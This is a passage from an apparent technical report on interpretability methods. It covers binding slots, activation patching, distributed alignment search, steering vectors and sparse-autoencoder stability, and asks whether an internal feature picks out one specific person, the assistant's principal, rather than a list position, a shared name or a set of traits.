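state after the question = part set by the text + address of the fact + small remainder

where the address depends only on the fact's order of mention. If this is right, changing the question from the first fact to the second should shift the state by the same vector in any list. Zhou averaged that shift over many lists of four facts and added it to the state for a new one. Take a list that begins "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth". If the question is about Petra, the edited model should answer "amaranth". The table gives the results over all changes from one place in the list to another. The upper limit comes from using the new list's own shift.

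| Model | Answered with the chosen fact | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.1% | 96.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.9% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.2% | 91.9% |

With random directions of the same length, the model chose that fact at most 0.01% of the time. The vector came from other names, foods and lists, so it cannot have encoded Freya's identity.

Reversing the order of the facts gives a more direct test. Zhou compared the shifts by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine was about 0.9 in all three models when the names were new but the order stayed the same, and between −0.82 and −0.93 when the two facts swapped places. So asking about Bob instead of Alice shifts the state in one direction if Bob comes second and in roughly the opposite direction if he comes first.

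The slot also depends on the order of the facts rather than the order of the people. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of cases like this, the state was closer to the pattern for the fact's place than to the one for the name's place.

The result also depends on the layer and the amount of training. Early layers mainly carried the name in the question, late-middle layers carried the order of the fact, and layers near the output carried the answer. An experimenter who patched only an early layer might therefore report a feature for Carol, while one who patched a later layer would find "the second fact". In OLMo-2-7B, the state still followed the name after 5 billion tokens of training but followed the order by 42 billion.

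Order does not explain everything, as Llama's 36% suggests. Llama's figure fell to 14% in short paragraphs with unrelated sentences mixed in. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) designed a swap in which each explanation predicts a different word. The recipient text was "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", with a question about Tim. The source text was "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann. They copied the state at the last token from the source run into the recipient run.

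| What the copied state carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The order of the pair (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

With 20 groups in the list, order almost completely controlled Gemma 2 2B's answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, order accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the name and the pointer had more influence. The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A formula combining all three signals predicted Gemma's answers with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for order alone.

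This mixture works poorly for people who share a name. Order can distinguish the two Maria Silvas within one set of notes, but it changes when the notes are rearranged, and their shared name can't distinguish them at all. To tell them apart after a rearrangement, the model would have to rely on something else, presumably their descriptions.

### Why success with new people can count against a person feature

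Researchers usually want a feature to work on examples they didn't use to find it. With binding, however, such success can mean that the feature doesn't track one specific person.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". The actual tokens were arbitrary, and the pairings changed every time. Using half of the entities, they computed the average state at the final token for questions about the first pair and for questions about the second. For questions about the other half, they subtracted one average from the final-token state and added the other. The networks switched to the other pair's attribute in up to 100% of cases.

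The vector works equally well for entities that weren't used to compute it, which shows that it represents "first pair" or "second pair" rather than a particular entity.

The result depended on varied training data. When each token had appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute, the edit switched 44% of answers. With a vocabulary of five tokens, it switched 23%. Networks trained on less varied data can apparently solve the task in other ways, so a failed slot test doesn't show that a model represents individuals.

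Li and Webb also ran a patch that nearly matches the order column of the prediction table. They put the same two pairs in opposite orders and asked about the same entity both times, so the right answer never changed. If a component represented the entity, its output would be the same in both runs, and copying it from one run to the other would have no effect. But copying the output of either of two attention heads in the first layer pushed the network towards the other entity's attribute, because those heads carried the entity's position in the order.

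### Three changes that tell a slot from a person

Suppose a researcher finds a candidate feature by comparing questions about the architect with questions about the bookkeeper, using notes that always introduce the architect first. The feature might track "the first person in the notes" rather than the architect and still pass both the installation and removal tests. It could also pass the check on unrelated facts, because it would bring in all of the architect's facts and nobody else's. The next table shows three changes that would reveal whether the feature tracks position.

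| Change | Feature for a slot | Feature for the name | Feature for the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notes introduce the bookkeeper first | selects the bookkeeper's facts | cannot separate the women | selects the principal's facts |
| The experimenter copies the value into a new conversation that lists the principal third | selects the facts about whoever comes first | selects the facts about any Maria Silva | selects the principal's facts |
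| The bookkeeper takes over the principal's keyboard | keeps its value if the slot is "the user" | keeps its value | changes |

Reordering is the easiest of the three, and Zhou's results show why it is necessary. It is best to shuffle the notes for every prompt, including those used to find the feature, so that neither woman is consistently linked to a slot.

A new conversation removes anything that depended on one particular text, but a feature can fail here only because the model has lost track of who is who. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairings a model can hold before its recall falls halfway to chance. Among 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, the number ranged from 3 to 24. The median was 3 for models trained with older methods and 16 for those trained with newer methods. Larger assistants probably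 manage more, but the experimenter should confirm that the unedited model can answer questions about everyone in the notes.

According to *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), models also keep an index for the context in which a fact holds, separate from the entity and its order. If the notes describe the principal both as she is and as she appears in a draft contract, a patch could switch between the two descriptions without changing the person. The new conversation should therefore state her facts in the same way.

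For an assistant, a change of speaker may matter most. The binding studies above used lists of facts about other people, so their results may not carry over to whoever is typing. An experimenter could start a conversation with the principal as the user, then insert a message such as "Maria is on site, this is her supplier's bookkeeper on her laptop". The account, the chat window and the label "user" stay the same. A feature that tracks the principal should then become less active, and copying back its earlier value should make the model treat the new sender as the principal. If two people share an account and nothing in the text reveals the change, no patch can separate them.

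A feature is unlikely to pass all three tests when the model knows the principal only from notes. Someone else can have her name, her slot is temporary, and the model's weights contain nothing about her. The best remaining candidate is a feature that represents a bundle of traits, which the model computes afresh from her description each time. Such a feature might pick her out among the people who write to the practice but still respond to a stranger who fits the same description.

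### Identity that is present but barely used

All these tests assume that changing the person in the prompt changes the answer. Robbani (2026) shows in *Readable, Faithful, Used* that this assumption can fail badly, though for demographic groups rather than individuals. Robbani prompted Mistral-7B to answer opinion-survey questions as a member of one of 169 groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, and compared the predictions with real answers from Pew Research Center surveys.

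The model's internal states did contain information about identity. For pairs of groups, Robbani compared the difference in their survey answers with the distance between the model's internal states for them. The rank correlation between the two reached 0.63, even after correcting for the search across more than a thousand places in the network. A single attention head reflected real differences for all six combinations of attributes in the study.

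Robbani then replaced the entire identity in the prompt. The measure was

shift = distance(answers as group A, real answers of group B) − distance(answers as group B, real answers of group B)

where the distance counts how much probability has to move along the answer scale, and how far, to turn one set of answers into the other. The average shift was about 0.004 and the model's total prediction error was about 0.37, so a complete change of identity moved the predictions by under 2% of their error. In a version of the model trained to follow instructions, the figure was 3.9%. In one example, two age groups really differed by 11 percentage points, and the swap moved the prediction by 1.7.

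Patching scores become unreliable when a full identity swap barely changes the model's answers. For groups defined by religion and party, a full swap moved the answers by 0.0020, while patching all 32 attention heads in layer 11 moved them by 0.0034. That is nominally 170% of the full effect, but it was not statistically significant. The clearest causal effect was for groups defined by race and political ideology, where the same patch recovered 42% of the full effect, even though the model's internal map of those groups was among its least accurate. Patching only the head with the good general map never significantly shifted the answers in the right direction, and for race and religion it shifted them the wrong way.

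Robbani patched only one model, one layer at a time, so copies of the same information in other layers could explain some of the null results. Opinions are also only loosely tied to demographics, while the answer to a question about who may approve an invoice should depend far more on identity. Still, a researcher who found a well-organised representation of an assistant's contacts would have to check that the assistant's answers depend on it. Swapping the people in the prompt is the quickest way to start, and it needs no access to the model's internal state.

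### Traits that change which individual a model retrieves

Animal re-identification poses the reverse problem, because the model's whole task is to recognise individuals. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) studied an image network trained to tell western lowland gorillas apart. The data were 45,232 pictures of 132 known animals. Training rewarded the network for placing pictures of the same gorilla close together and included no labels for sex or age.

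Sex and age nevertheless appeared as directions in the network's internal state. A probe for sex, tested on gorillas absent from both its own training data and the network's, ranked a picture of a male above one of a female 91% of the time. In the same test, a probe for age ranked a picture of an adult above one of a younger animal 89% of the time.

To test whether the network used these directions, the researchers steered each picture's state towards the opposite sex and let the network finish its computation. They then found the five most similar pictures in a gallery and counted the gorilla that appeared most often as the match. At a moderate strength, steering changed the match from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex for 24% of the pictures. Steering along random directions did so for fewer than 4%.

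The researchers also checked whether steering had damaged the representation. They measured the distance from each gallery picture to its nearest neighbour and set the limit of the normal range at the 99th percentile of those distances. At the strength that produced the 24% figure, fewer than 1% of the edited pictures fell outside this range. At higher strengths more pictures switched, but nearly all of them fell outside it. Steering by age had a substantial effect only at strengths that pushed many pictures out of the range, so the evidence that the network uses age is much weaker.

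The sex direction thus has a causal effect on which individual the network retrieves, although it represents a trait shared by half the population. An experimenter who looked only at the retrieved gorilla's name could easily mistake the direction for part of a particular animal's identity. The same mistake could happen with an assistant if steering a direction for "architect" made it treat the bookkeeper as the principal.

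The search also left out every other picture of the same gorilla. Nolting and colleagues explain that pictures of one animal cluster so tightly that steering would otherwise have been impossible. Their experiment therefore measured which other gorilla an animal most resembles. It did not test whether the edit could make the network mistake the animal for another gorilla while its own pictures were available. A comparable test for the principal would have to keep her among the possible answers.

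## How the tests fail outside familiar conditions

Nolting and colleagues counted how many of their steered gorilla pictures left the network's normal range, but many interventions come without such a check. "Out of distribution" can describe two different problems. An off-distribution state occurs when the experimenter's edit produces an internal state unlike those that ordinary inputs produce, which can make the result wrong even for the tested inputs. A distribution shift occurs when the model later receives inputs unlike the tested ones. The result is then still right about the tested inputs but a poor guide to the later ones.

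### Natural values in unnatural combinations

As in the invoice example, a copied value can be natural while its combination with the rest of the state is not. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a circle. Suppose all natural states of one kind lie within a distance r of a centre. Measured from that centre, one state is (r, 0) and another is (0, r). A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other produces (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

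√(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r

A patch can combine two naturally occurring coordinates into a pair that does not occur naturally. Some patches still produce a state inside the circle of radius r. For example, taking the first coordinate from (0.5r, 0) and the second from (0, 0.5r) gives (0.5r, 0.5r), which is about 0.71r from the centre.

Grant and colleagues prove that a set of states is safe under every such patch only if any value of one coordinate can occur with any value of the others. Among shapes without dents or holes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. Features in real text are rarely this independent. For example, the architect's messages usually mention drawings, and the bookkeeper's usually mention ledgers.

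They also measured the problem in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three common methods:

- adding an average difference between two conditions, as Feng and Steinhardt did to exchange binding IDs;
- replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it;
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a set of directions until patching along them produces the desired answers.

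Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the least total movement that turns one cloud of points into another. All three methods produced states further from the natural ones than natural states were from each other. The autoencoder shifted the states even when the researchers edited no latents, so an experimenter who edits a latent and then inserts the reconstruction starts from a state that has already moved. Moving the original state along the latent's direction, as Che and Li did, avoids this initial shift.

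### Harmless and harmful divergence

A state can be unnatural without misleading researchers. In the Lindqvist example, the logit of "violin" was the sum of the first two entries and the logit of "piano" was half the third. Adding (5, −5, 0) might move the state far from any natural one, but it wouldn't change either logit. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless because it lies in the behavioural null space, the set of changes that don't affect the output. They add that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. The same edit would mislead a researcher who wanted to know what the first entry contributes on its own.

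Divergence becomes harmful, which they call "pernicious", when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states but affects the answer after the edit. They demonstrate this with a small network. In this report, its two classes stand for the two women called Maria Silva, each with two kinds of message. The network computes a score from three units, and a positive score means "principal".

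| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal, message A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Principal, message B: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bookkeeper, message A: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bookkeeper, message B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bookkeeper A plus the average difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bookkeeper B plus the average difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

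The average difference between the women is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it makes the network classify both of the bookkeeper's messages as the principal's, so the edit appears to succeed. But the network classifies message A this way only because of unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural states. Unit 3 adds the first two entries and subtracts the last two, so the edited state (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5.

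When Grant and colleagues moved this edited state to the nearest mixture of the principal's natural states, unit 3 became inactive and the score dropped to zero. That mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the exact average of her two natural states, so the network doesn't detect the principal at that average. A direction built from averages can therefore mislead even when every averaged state is natural.

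A harmful edit may also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the edited state gives the expected answer when a context value is below 0.75, but gives an unrelated third class when the value is higher. Natural states never switch to that class while the value is below 1. Similarly, a patch might work on every question about invoices but disrupt an answer about a delivery date. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test every context. They recommend reporting how far the edited states diverge from natural ones and repeating the intervention in several contexts.

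### A penalty for unnatural states

To keep patched states closer to natural ones, Grant and colleagues add a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, when they train DAS directions. Suppose a patch should produce the state for "the principal, asking about a ledger". The experimenter collects natural states with that combination and averages them into a target, c. The penalty on the patched state ĥ is

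½‖ĥ − c‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, c)

In the language model, a small weight on this penalty reduced the divergence without making the patches less accurate. The researchers also trained directions on an artificial ten-class task, using a modified penalty and no reward for the right answer. The earth mover's distance was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The new directions also worked better on classes left out of training. Across runs, the divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes. This suggests that avoiding off-distribution states can also help a feature keep working after a distribution shift, though the evidence comes from a very simple task.

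The penalty reduces harmless divergence as well as harmful divergence, and even a small divergence could activate a hidden pathway. It also requires natural examples of the desired combination, and the language-model dataset contained so few that Grant and colleagues had to generate more. An experimenter could write messages in which the architect discusses ledgers, but if she never does so in practice, the average of the model's internal states on those messages would be a doubtful standard of what is natural.

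### A patch that activates a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows how a patch can produce exactly the right answer through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Its toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values and returns x.

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only the third value carries the signal. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is causally disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

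Suppose an input of 5 is patched into an input of 1 along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The natural states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and their readings along v differ by 4/√2. The patch therefore adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0), which gives the state (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching only the third value gives (1, 0, 5) and also an output of 5. Both patches have a perfect installation score, but the one along v works by changing the dormant value from 0 to 2.

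To pass the installation test, a direction's value must differ between the two inputs, and changing that value must be able to change the answer. One part of the direction v meets the first requirement, and an unrelated part meets the second. A direction for the principal could pass in the same way. One part might record which Maria Silva is writing, in a form that no later layer uses. The other might make the model more likely to answer "yes" in general, though neither woman's messages normally activate it.

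The paper proposes a way to detect a dormant pathway in an MLP. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP but only 768 entries in its residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity cannot affect the MLP's output. The experimenter removes the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions and patches along the rest. If the effect remains, that is evidence against a dormant pathway.

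The researchers applied this check to GPT-2's name task, in which the sentence repeats "John" and the right answer is "Mary". They trained DAS directions to carry the order of the two names. The next table shows how much the log odds of the correct name over the repeated one fell. A fall of 100% brings the average log odds to zero, which means the model favours neither name on average.

| What the patch copies | MLP neurons, layer 8 | Residual stream, layer 8 |
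|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect, and copying all the neurons pushes the model slightly toward the original answer. The researchers conclude that the MLP direction activates a dormant pathway, but they accept the residual-stream direction as faithful to the model's computation.

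### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check can also reject a good direction. In the toy network, the direction of the third value is (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching 5 into 1 along this vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8, only a fifth of the full change from 1 to 5.

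The result depends on the vector's length. The same vector gives the full output of 5 when rescaled to length one. But the suspicious direction v also gives 5 when rescaled, because the output depends on only one direction and both remainders lie along it. Without rescaling, v keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the good direction. The check therefore cannot expose v in the toy network, with or without rescaling. It has a better chance in a real MLP, whose output depends on hundreds of directions.

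Wu and colleagues also find the GPT-2 evidence weak because the MLP direction reduced the log odds by 46.7% but changed only 4.2% of the predictions. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* argues that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component can matter without changing many answers on its own. In a separate experiment on factual recall, the researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may mean only "return the other input's answer". An experimenter looking for a person feature should therefore train on many pairs and test on new ones.

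The deeper disagreement is about what a successful patch shows. Wu and colleagues think a well-supported case of this effect reveals the network's latent causal structure. That may be right for a study of what a network can compute. But a person feature has to be one the network uses, and a pathway that ordinary messages leave inactive does not meet that condition.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

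In the GPT-2 table, the trained residual-stream direction changed the answer more than the whole state containing it did. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, November 2026) shows that the training objective often produces this extra effect, so a higher score may not mean a cleaner feature.

Let Δ be the difference between the source state and the recipient state, and let w give the rate at which the log odds change with each entry of the state. To first order, meaning that the log odds change in proportion to the edit, the effects are

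effect of copying the whole state = w · Δ

effect of patching along a unit direction d = (d · Δ)(d · w)

The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the others opposes its own.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example in which the state has two entries, with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying the whole state has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w is about (0.924, 0.383), and patching along it has an effect of 0.924 × 1.307 ≈ 1.21. Patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of about −0.21. The extra effect of the first patch comes from moving the state 0.35 units along the second entry, where the two inputs don't differ.

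The excess can be much larger in a language model. Tanyel and Ayvaz gave the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B a movie review with either positive or negative wording and measured the log odds of "terrible" against "great". They used the total effect of switching the input, called the natural contrast, as their unit. Copying the whole last state before the output reproduces this contrast exactly. Patching that state along one DAS direction produced 2.98 times the contrast, so to first order the rest of the state contributes about −2 times the contrast.

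DAS often trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the source's answer even after the patch's effect exceeds what the source input itself produces. Across fourteen models, the median effect at the last state was 1.64 to 3.00 times the natural contrast. When Tanyel and Ayvaz started from the same directions but trained them to match the contrast, the median result was only 3.0% away from it. The excess from cross-entropy training usually persisted on new test examples, because a direction can exaggerate the effect in the same way for every example.

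Before any training, the angle θ between the average change in the state and the direction that affects the answer predicts the largest possible ratio when all the examples share that direction:

largest ratio = ½ (1 + 1 / cos θ)

The median angle in their two-answer tasks was 79.7°, for which the formula gives about 3.3.

Earlier in the network, a direction learned by DAS can also work by changing what the model attends to. At the review's verb in layer 10, whole-state patching produced about 0.10 of the natural contrast, while the DAS direction produced 0.86. When the researchers held later attention weights at their unedited values, the DAS effect fell to 0.09. Across six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, DAS had an effect but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, though most of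 these DAS effects were small.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a three-step check for any learned effect:

1. Copy the whole state at the same layer and token, alone or together with one other region of the layer, and use the larger effect as the reference.
2. Report the learned effect divided by this reference. If the ratio is above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and not to a cleaner feature.
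3. If the reference is not clearly above zero, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the model uses that place.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention fixed. In the invoice example, the natural contrast was 5. If patching a DAS direction for the principal changed the log odds by 15, and patching the whole state at that token changed them by 4, the ratio of the two changes would be 3.75. The installation score of 3 would then be a reason for suspicion.

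The check measures only the size of an effect, so v would pass it in the toy network with the dormant value, where patching along v changes the output by exactly as much as copying the whole state. The study also covers only patching, not steering or ablation, and its tests inside the network mostly used models with at most a billion parameters. Its theory suggests that a difference of averages is a safer direction to start with. If each pair of inputs changes the state along the same line, patching along that difference has, to first order, no larger effect than patching the whole state.

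### Recognition can outlast control

A feature could pass every check so far and still fail when the wording changes. *From Correlation to Cause* reports tests of GPT-2 latents that respond to particular names, using prompts with new sentence content and reworded prompts. In both cases, a latent still perfectly separated prompts in which its name was the correct answer from prompts without the name. But ablating the latent had less effect on the answer after the rewording.

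The same thing could happen with a person, as in the invoice example. Suppose the feature's value is 8 for the principal and 1 for the bookkeeper, and the researcher counts anything above 4.5 as the principal. If the principal changes her surname and her value falls to 5, the detector still identifies her. Before the change, installing 8 in the bookkeeper's thread raised the log odds of "yes" from −2 to 1. If the effect is proportional to the change in value, installing 5 raises them only to about −0.3, so the answer stays "no".

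A more general finding also supports testing recognition and control separately. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a continuous range of directions in three model families while holding the side effects of steering fixed. The direction that best detected a concept was not the one that best steered the model towards it. So if a probe for the principal keeps working after she changes jobs, that is little evidence that an edit along the same direction would keep working too.

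### New wording and new tasks

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, which found that steering directions often generalised poorly, even to slightly reworded versions of the prompts that produced them. On familiar prompts, steering had a strong effect on some examples but no effect or the opposite effect on others. An average over many messages could therefore hide a person feature's failure on some of them.

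Changing the task can be just as damaging. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 directions extracted from prompts that elicited a particular style. With these directions applied, the model expressed the intended traits significantly less when summarising and writing emails. The task would change in a similar way if a researcher found the principal's feature using short factual questions and the assistant then handled her correspondence.

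When a direction fails in a new setting, the setting may be the cause. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found that the effect of steering depended mainly on the setting where a direction was applied, not the one where it was trained. Directions from any of the datasets worked on one set of difficult science questions, but steering had little effect in some other settings. A useful control is to find a new direction in the new setting, because if that one also fails, the old direction was not the cause of the failure.

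There may be a trade-off between how strongly a direction steers a model and how stable its effect is across different kinds of prompts. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared two ways of using attention-head outputs to build a direction for a relation between words. One produced "function vectors" and the other "concept vectors". The concept vectors steered the model less strongly, but their effects were more stable when the examples used to build them came from French prompts or multiple-choice questions instead of open-ended English ones. A researcher who keeps only the candidate with the largest effect in one format may discard another whose effect is more stable across formats.

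### A new name, role or appearance

The studies above concern names, styles and question formats, so they apply to a changing person only by analogy, but they do suggest what to retest. If Maria Silva changes her name to Maria Reis, early messages may mention both surnames and later ones only the new one. The researcher should repeat the name swap on the later messages, both reading the feature and patching it. If the feature works only while the old surname is in the text, it fails the persistence test.

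A change of role is easier to misread because it may also change the right answer. If the principal sells the practice and loses her authority over invoices, "no" becomes correct even though she is still the same person. A question about her birthplace would test whether the feature tracks her identity rather than her role. If it still identifies her, patching it should change the answer to that question as before.

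The closest evidence on changes in appearance comes from image models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) took the most active latents for each picture and had another model judge whether their labels matched the picture. The labels matched less often on 200 pictures with unfamiliar content and 200 with an altered appearance than on 200 familiar ones, and the gap was larger in later layers. The study did not test recognition of individuals, but a feature labelled "the principal" could start to respond to something else once her hair goes grey or the photographs come from a new camera.

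A feature's failure to respond to unfamiliar people is also weaker evidence than it seems that the feature tracks one person. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) warns that a feature may reject unseen inputs without being robust to new ones, and advises checking whether it has also become worse at detecting familiar examples. A feature that barely responds to anything will also fail to respond to the person's namesakes. In the same paper, an autoencoder was trained without pictures of tench, a kind of fish, but a combination of latents learned from other classes still detected tench with an F1 score of 0.80. A combination of latents could likewise detect the principal even if none of them had ever tracked her.

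### Further training and retrained autoencoders

A model update can change the later layers that give a feature its effect. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), training a model to detect steering changed the direction in which the model carried an inserted signal forward. But in the entity-cell study, nearly all the top neurons stayed the same after further training. Neither result is specific to a private person, so it is safest to repeat the tests after every update.

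Retraining a sparse autoencoder can change which features it finds, even though the language model stays the same. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. On a layer of Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders shared only 30% of their 131,000 latents. A latent that seems to track the principal might therefore be missing from the next autoencoder.

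Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. Two such directions can be up to about 46° apart, so matched latents may not represent the same feature. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

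The unstable latents were active on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and they mattered less to the model's predictions. Automatic descriptions of them mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents. A private person's feature would be rare and might easily be a detector for part of a surname, so it could well be unstable too. But the unstable latents of different runs together covered much the same region of the state space, so an unstable latent can be one of several ways to divide up real structure. If the person's latent disappears, the researcher could patch the region that the runs share before concluding that the model doesn't represent that person.

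The stability of latents also depends on the autoencoder's settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders that allow only a fixed number of latents to be active on each token. In Pythia-70M, about 64% of latents were stable across three runs when 64 could be active, 56% when 128 could, and 3% when 256 could. Longer training generally increased stability in the first two settings.

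Lim and colleagues could also predict stability from a single run, using six simple statistics that ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how closely a latent's direction resembled those of its ten nearest neighbours. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, latents in crowded regions were more stable. Matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, which suggests that crowded latents were not merely being paired with a neighbour's match. When testing whether a latent tracks one person, stability and exclusivity are therefore separate questions, because a latent with many close neighbours may reappear in every run and still respond to that person's colleagues.

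Researchers can make autoencoders more stable. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on large weights when they trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M. More latents then recurred across three runs, and steering succeeded about twice as often. Researchers can also save a tested direction and reuse it as long as the language model doesn't change. Retraining matters most when a model update forces them to search for the principal again.

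### Matching controls to failures

Each control addresses a particular failure, and most leave something open.

| Failure | Control | What the control can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The edit produces an off-distribution state | Compare edited states with natural ones, using the distance between natural states as a baseline | A small divergence that activates a hidden pathway |
| The patch works through a dormant pathway | Remove the disconnected part and patch again; look for units that are active only after the edit | Cases like the toy network, where the check cannot separate the directions |
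| The training objective inflates the effect | Copy the whole state at the same place | A wrong direction with an effect of normal size |
| The wording or task changes | Repeat both the reading and the intervention on new kinds of prompt | Settings that nobody thought to include |
| The person's name, role or appearance changes | Repeat the identity swaps with her new details, including questions whose answers should stay the same | Later changes, and changes that leave no clue in the input |
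| The model receives further training | Repeat all the causal tests on the updated model | The next update |
| A retrained autoencoder lacks the latent | Train several autoencoders and test the region they share | A stable latent that also responds to other people |

The controls cannot replace one another. Testing on new examples usually did not remove the inflated effects of DAS, so success on unseen messages doesn't rule out a problem with the intervention. Even a perfectly natural patch doesn't show whether the feature would still track the principal after a change of surname. If time is short, whole-state patching is a good first test because it needs no training and only a few extra runs per pair of inputs. For an assistant in daily use, the identity swaps need repeating whenever the principal's circumstances or the model change.

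## Which person in the world a feature refers to

A feature refers to a person if it stands for that person, even if it sometimes responds to somebody else by mistake. Identity swaps, patches and their controls all work on a model's inputs or its internal state, and the model has contact with the principal only through an email account. A feature could therefore pass every test and still leave it unclear which woman in Porto it refers to.

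### Why internal tests leave the answer open

The argument has four steps.

1. A causal test gives the model an input x, makes an edit e to its internal state (or none), and records the answer y.
2. If the weights and the random seed stay fixed, the answer depends only on the input and the edit, so y = f(x, e).
3. Two people, A and B, would give the model the same inputs throughout the test, so x_A = x_B.
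4. Then f(x_A, e) = f(x_B, e) for every edit. Every ablation and patch gives the same result whichever of them is at the keyboard.

It follows that no such result can show whether the feature refers to A or to B.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which holds only for people who match on every channel the model has for as long as the test lasts, so it fails for the two Maria Silvas if the model can tell their messages apart. The conclusion also allows for a fact about whom the feature refers to, as long as the tests can't detect that fact.

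A stronger version of the argument covers training. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) imagine English*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If people had written the same training text in English*, the model would plausibly have learned the same weights. Similarly, if the principal's twin had written every one of the principal's emails, letter for letter, training on them would have produced the same network, so someone who knew all the weights still couldn't tell which twin wrote the emails.

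### Five cases

Identical twins are the simplest case. Suppose the assistant recognises people in site photographs, and the principal's twin produces almost the same internal state as the principal. Two researchers could agree about every measurement and still disagree about what the feature refers to. One concludes that it refers to the principal and that its response to her sister is an error, while the other concludes that it refers to either twin.

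An impostor who takes over the principal's account resembles the octopus in a thought experiment by Bender and Koller. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes a version in which two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. An octopus learns the patterns in their messages, cuts the cable and answers each of them in the other's place. The castaways may never notice. An assistant might also fail to notice an impostor who had studied enough of the principal's old emails.

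If two colleagues have always shared one login, there was never a period when only one of them supplied the inputs, so the feature may have formed around their combined habits.

A simulation of the principal, such as a language model trained on her correspondence, could match her style and most of her knowledge, and unlike the impostor, it gets both from her.

In the last case, the principal has died, but her scheduled messages keep going out. The feature could still refer to her, just as "Napoleon" still refers to Napoleon. But the assistant would be following instructions that no living person endorses, so its actions could be wrong even if the feature refers to the right person.

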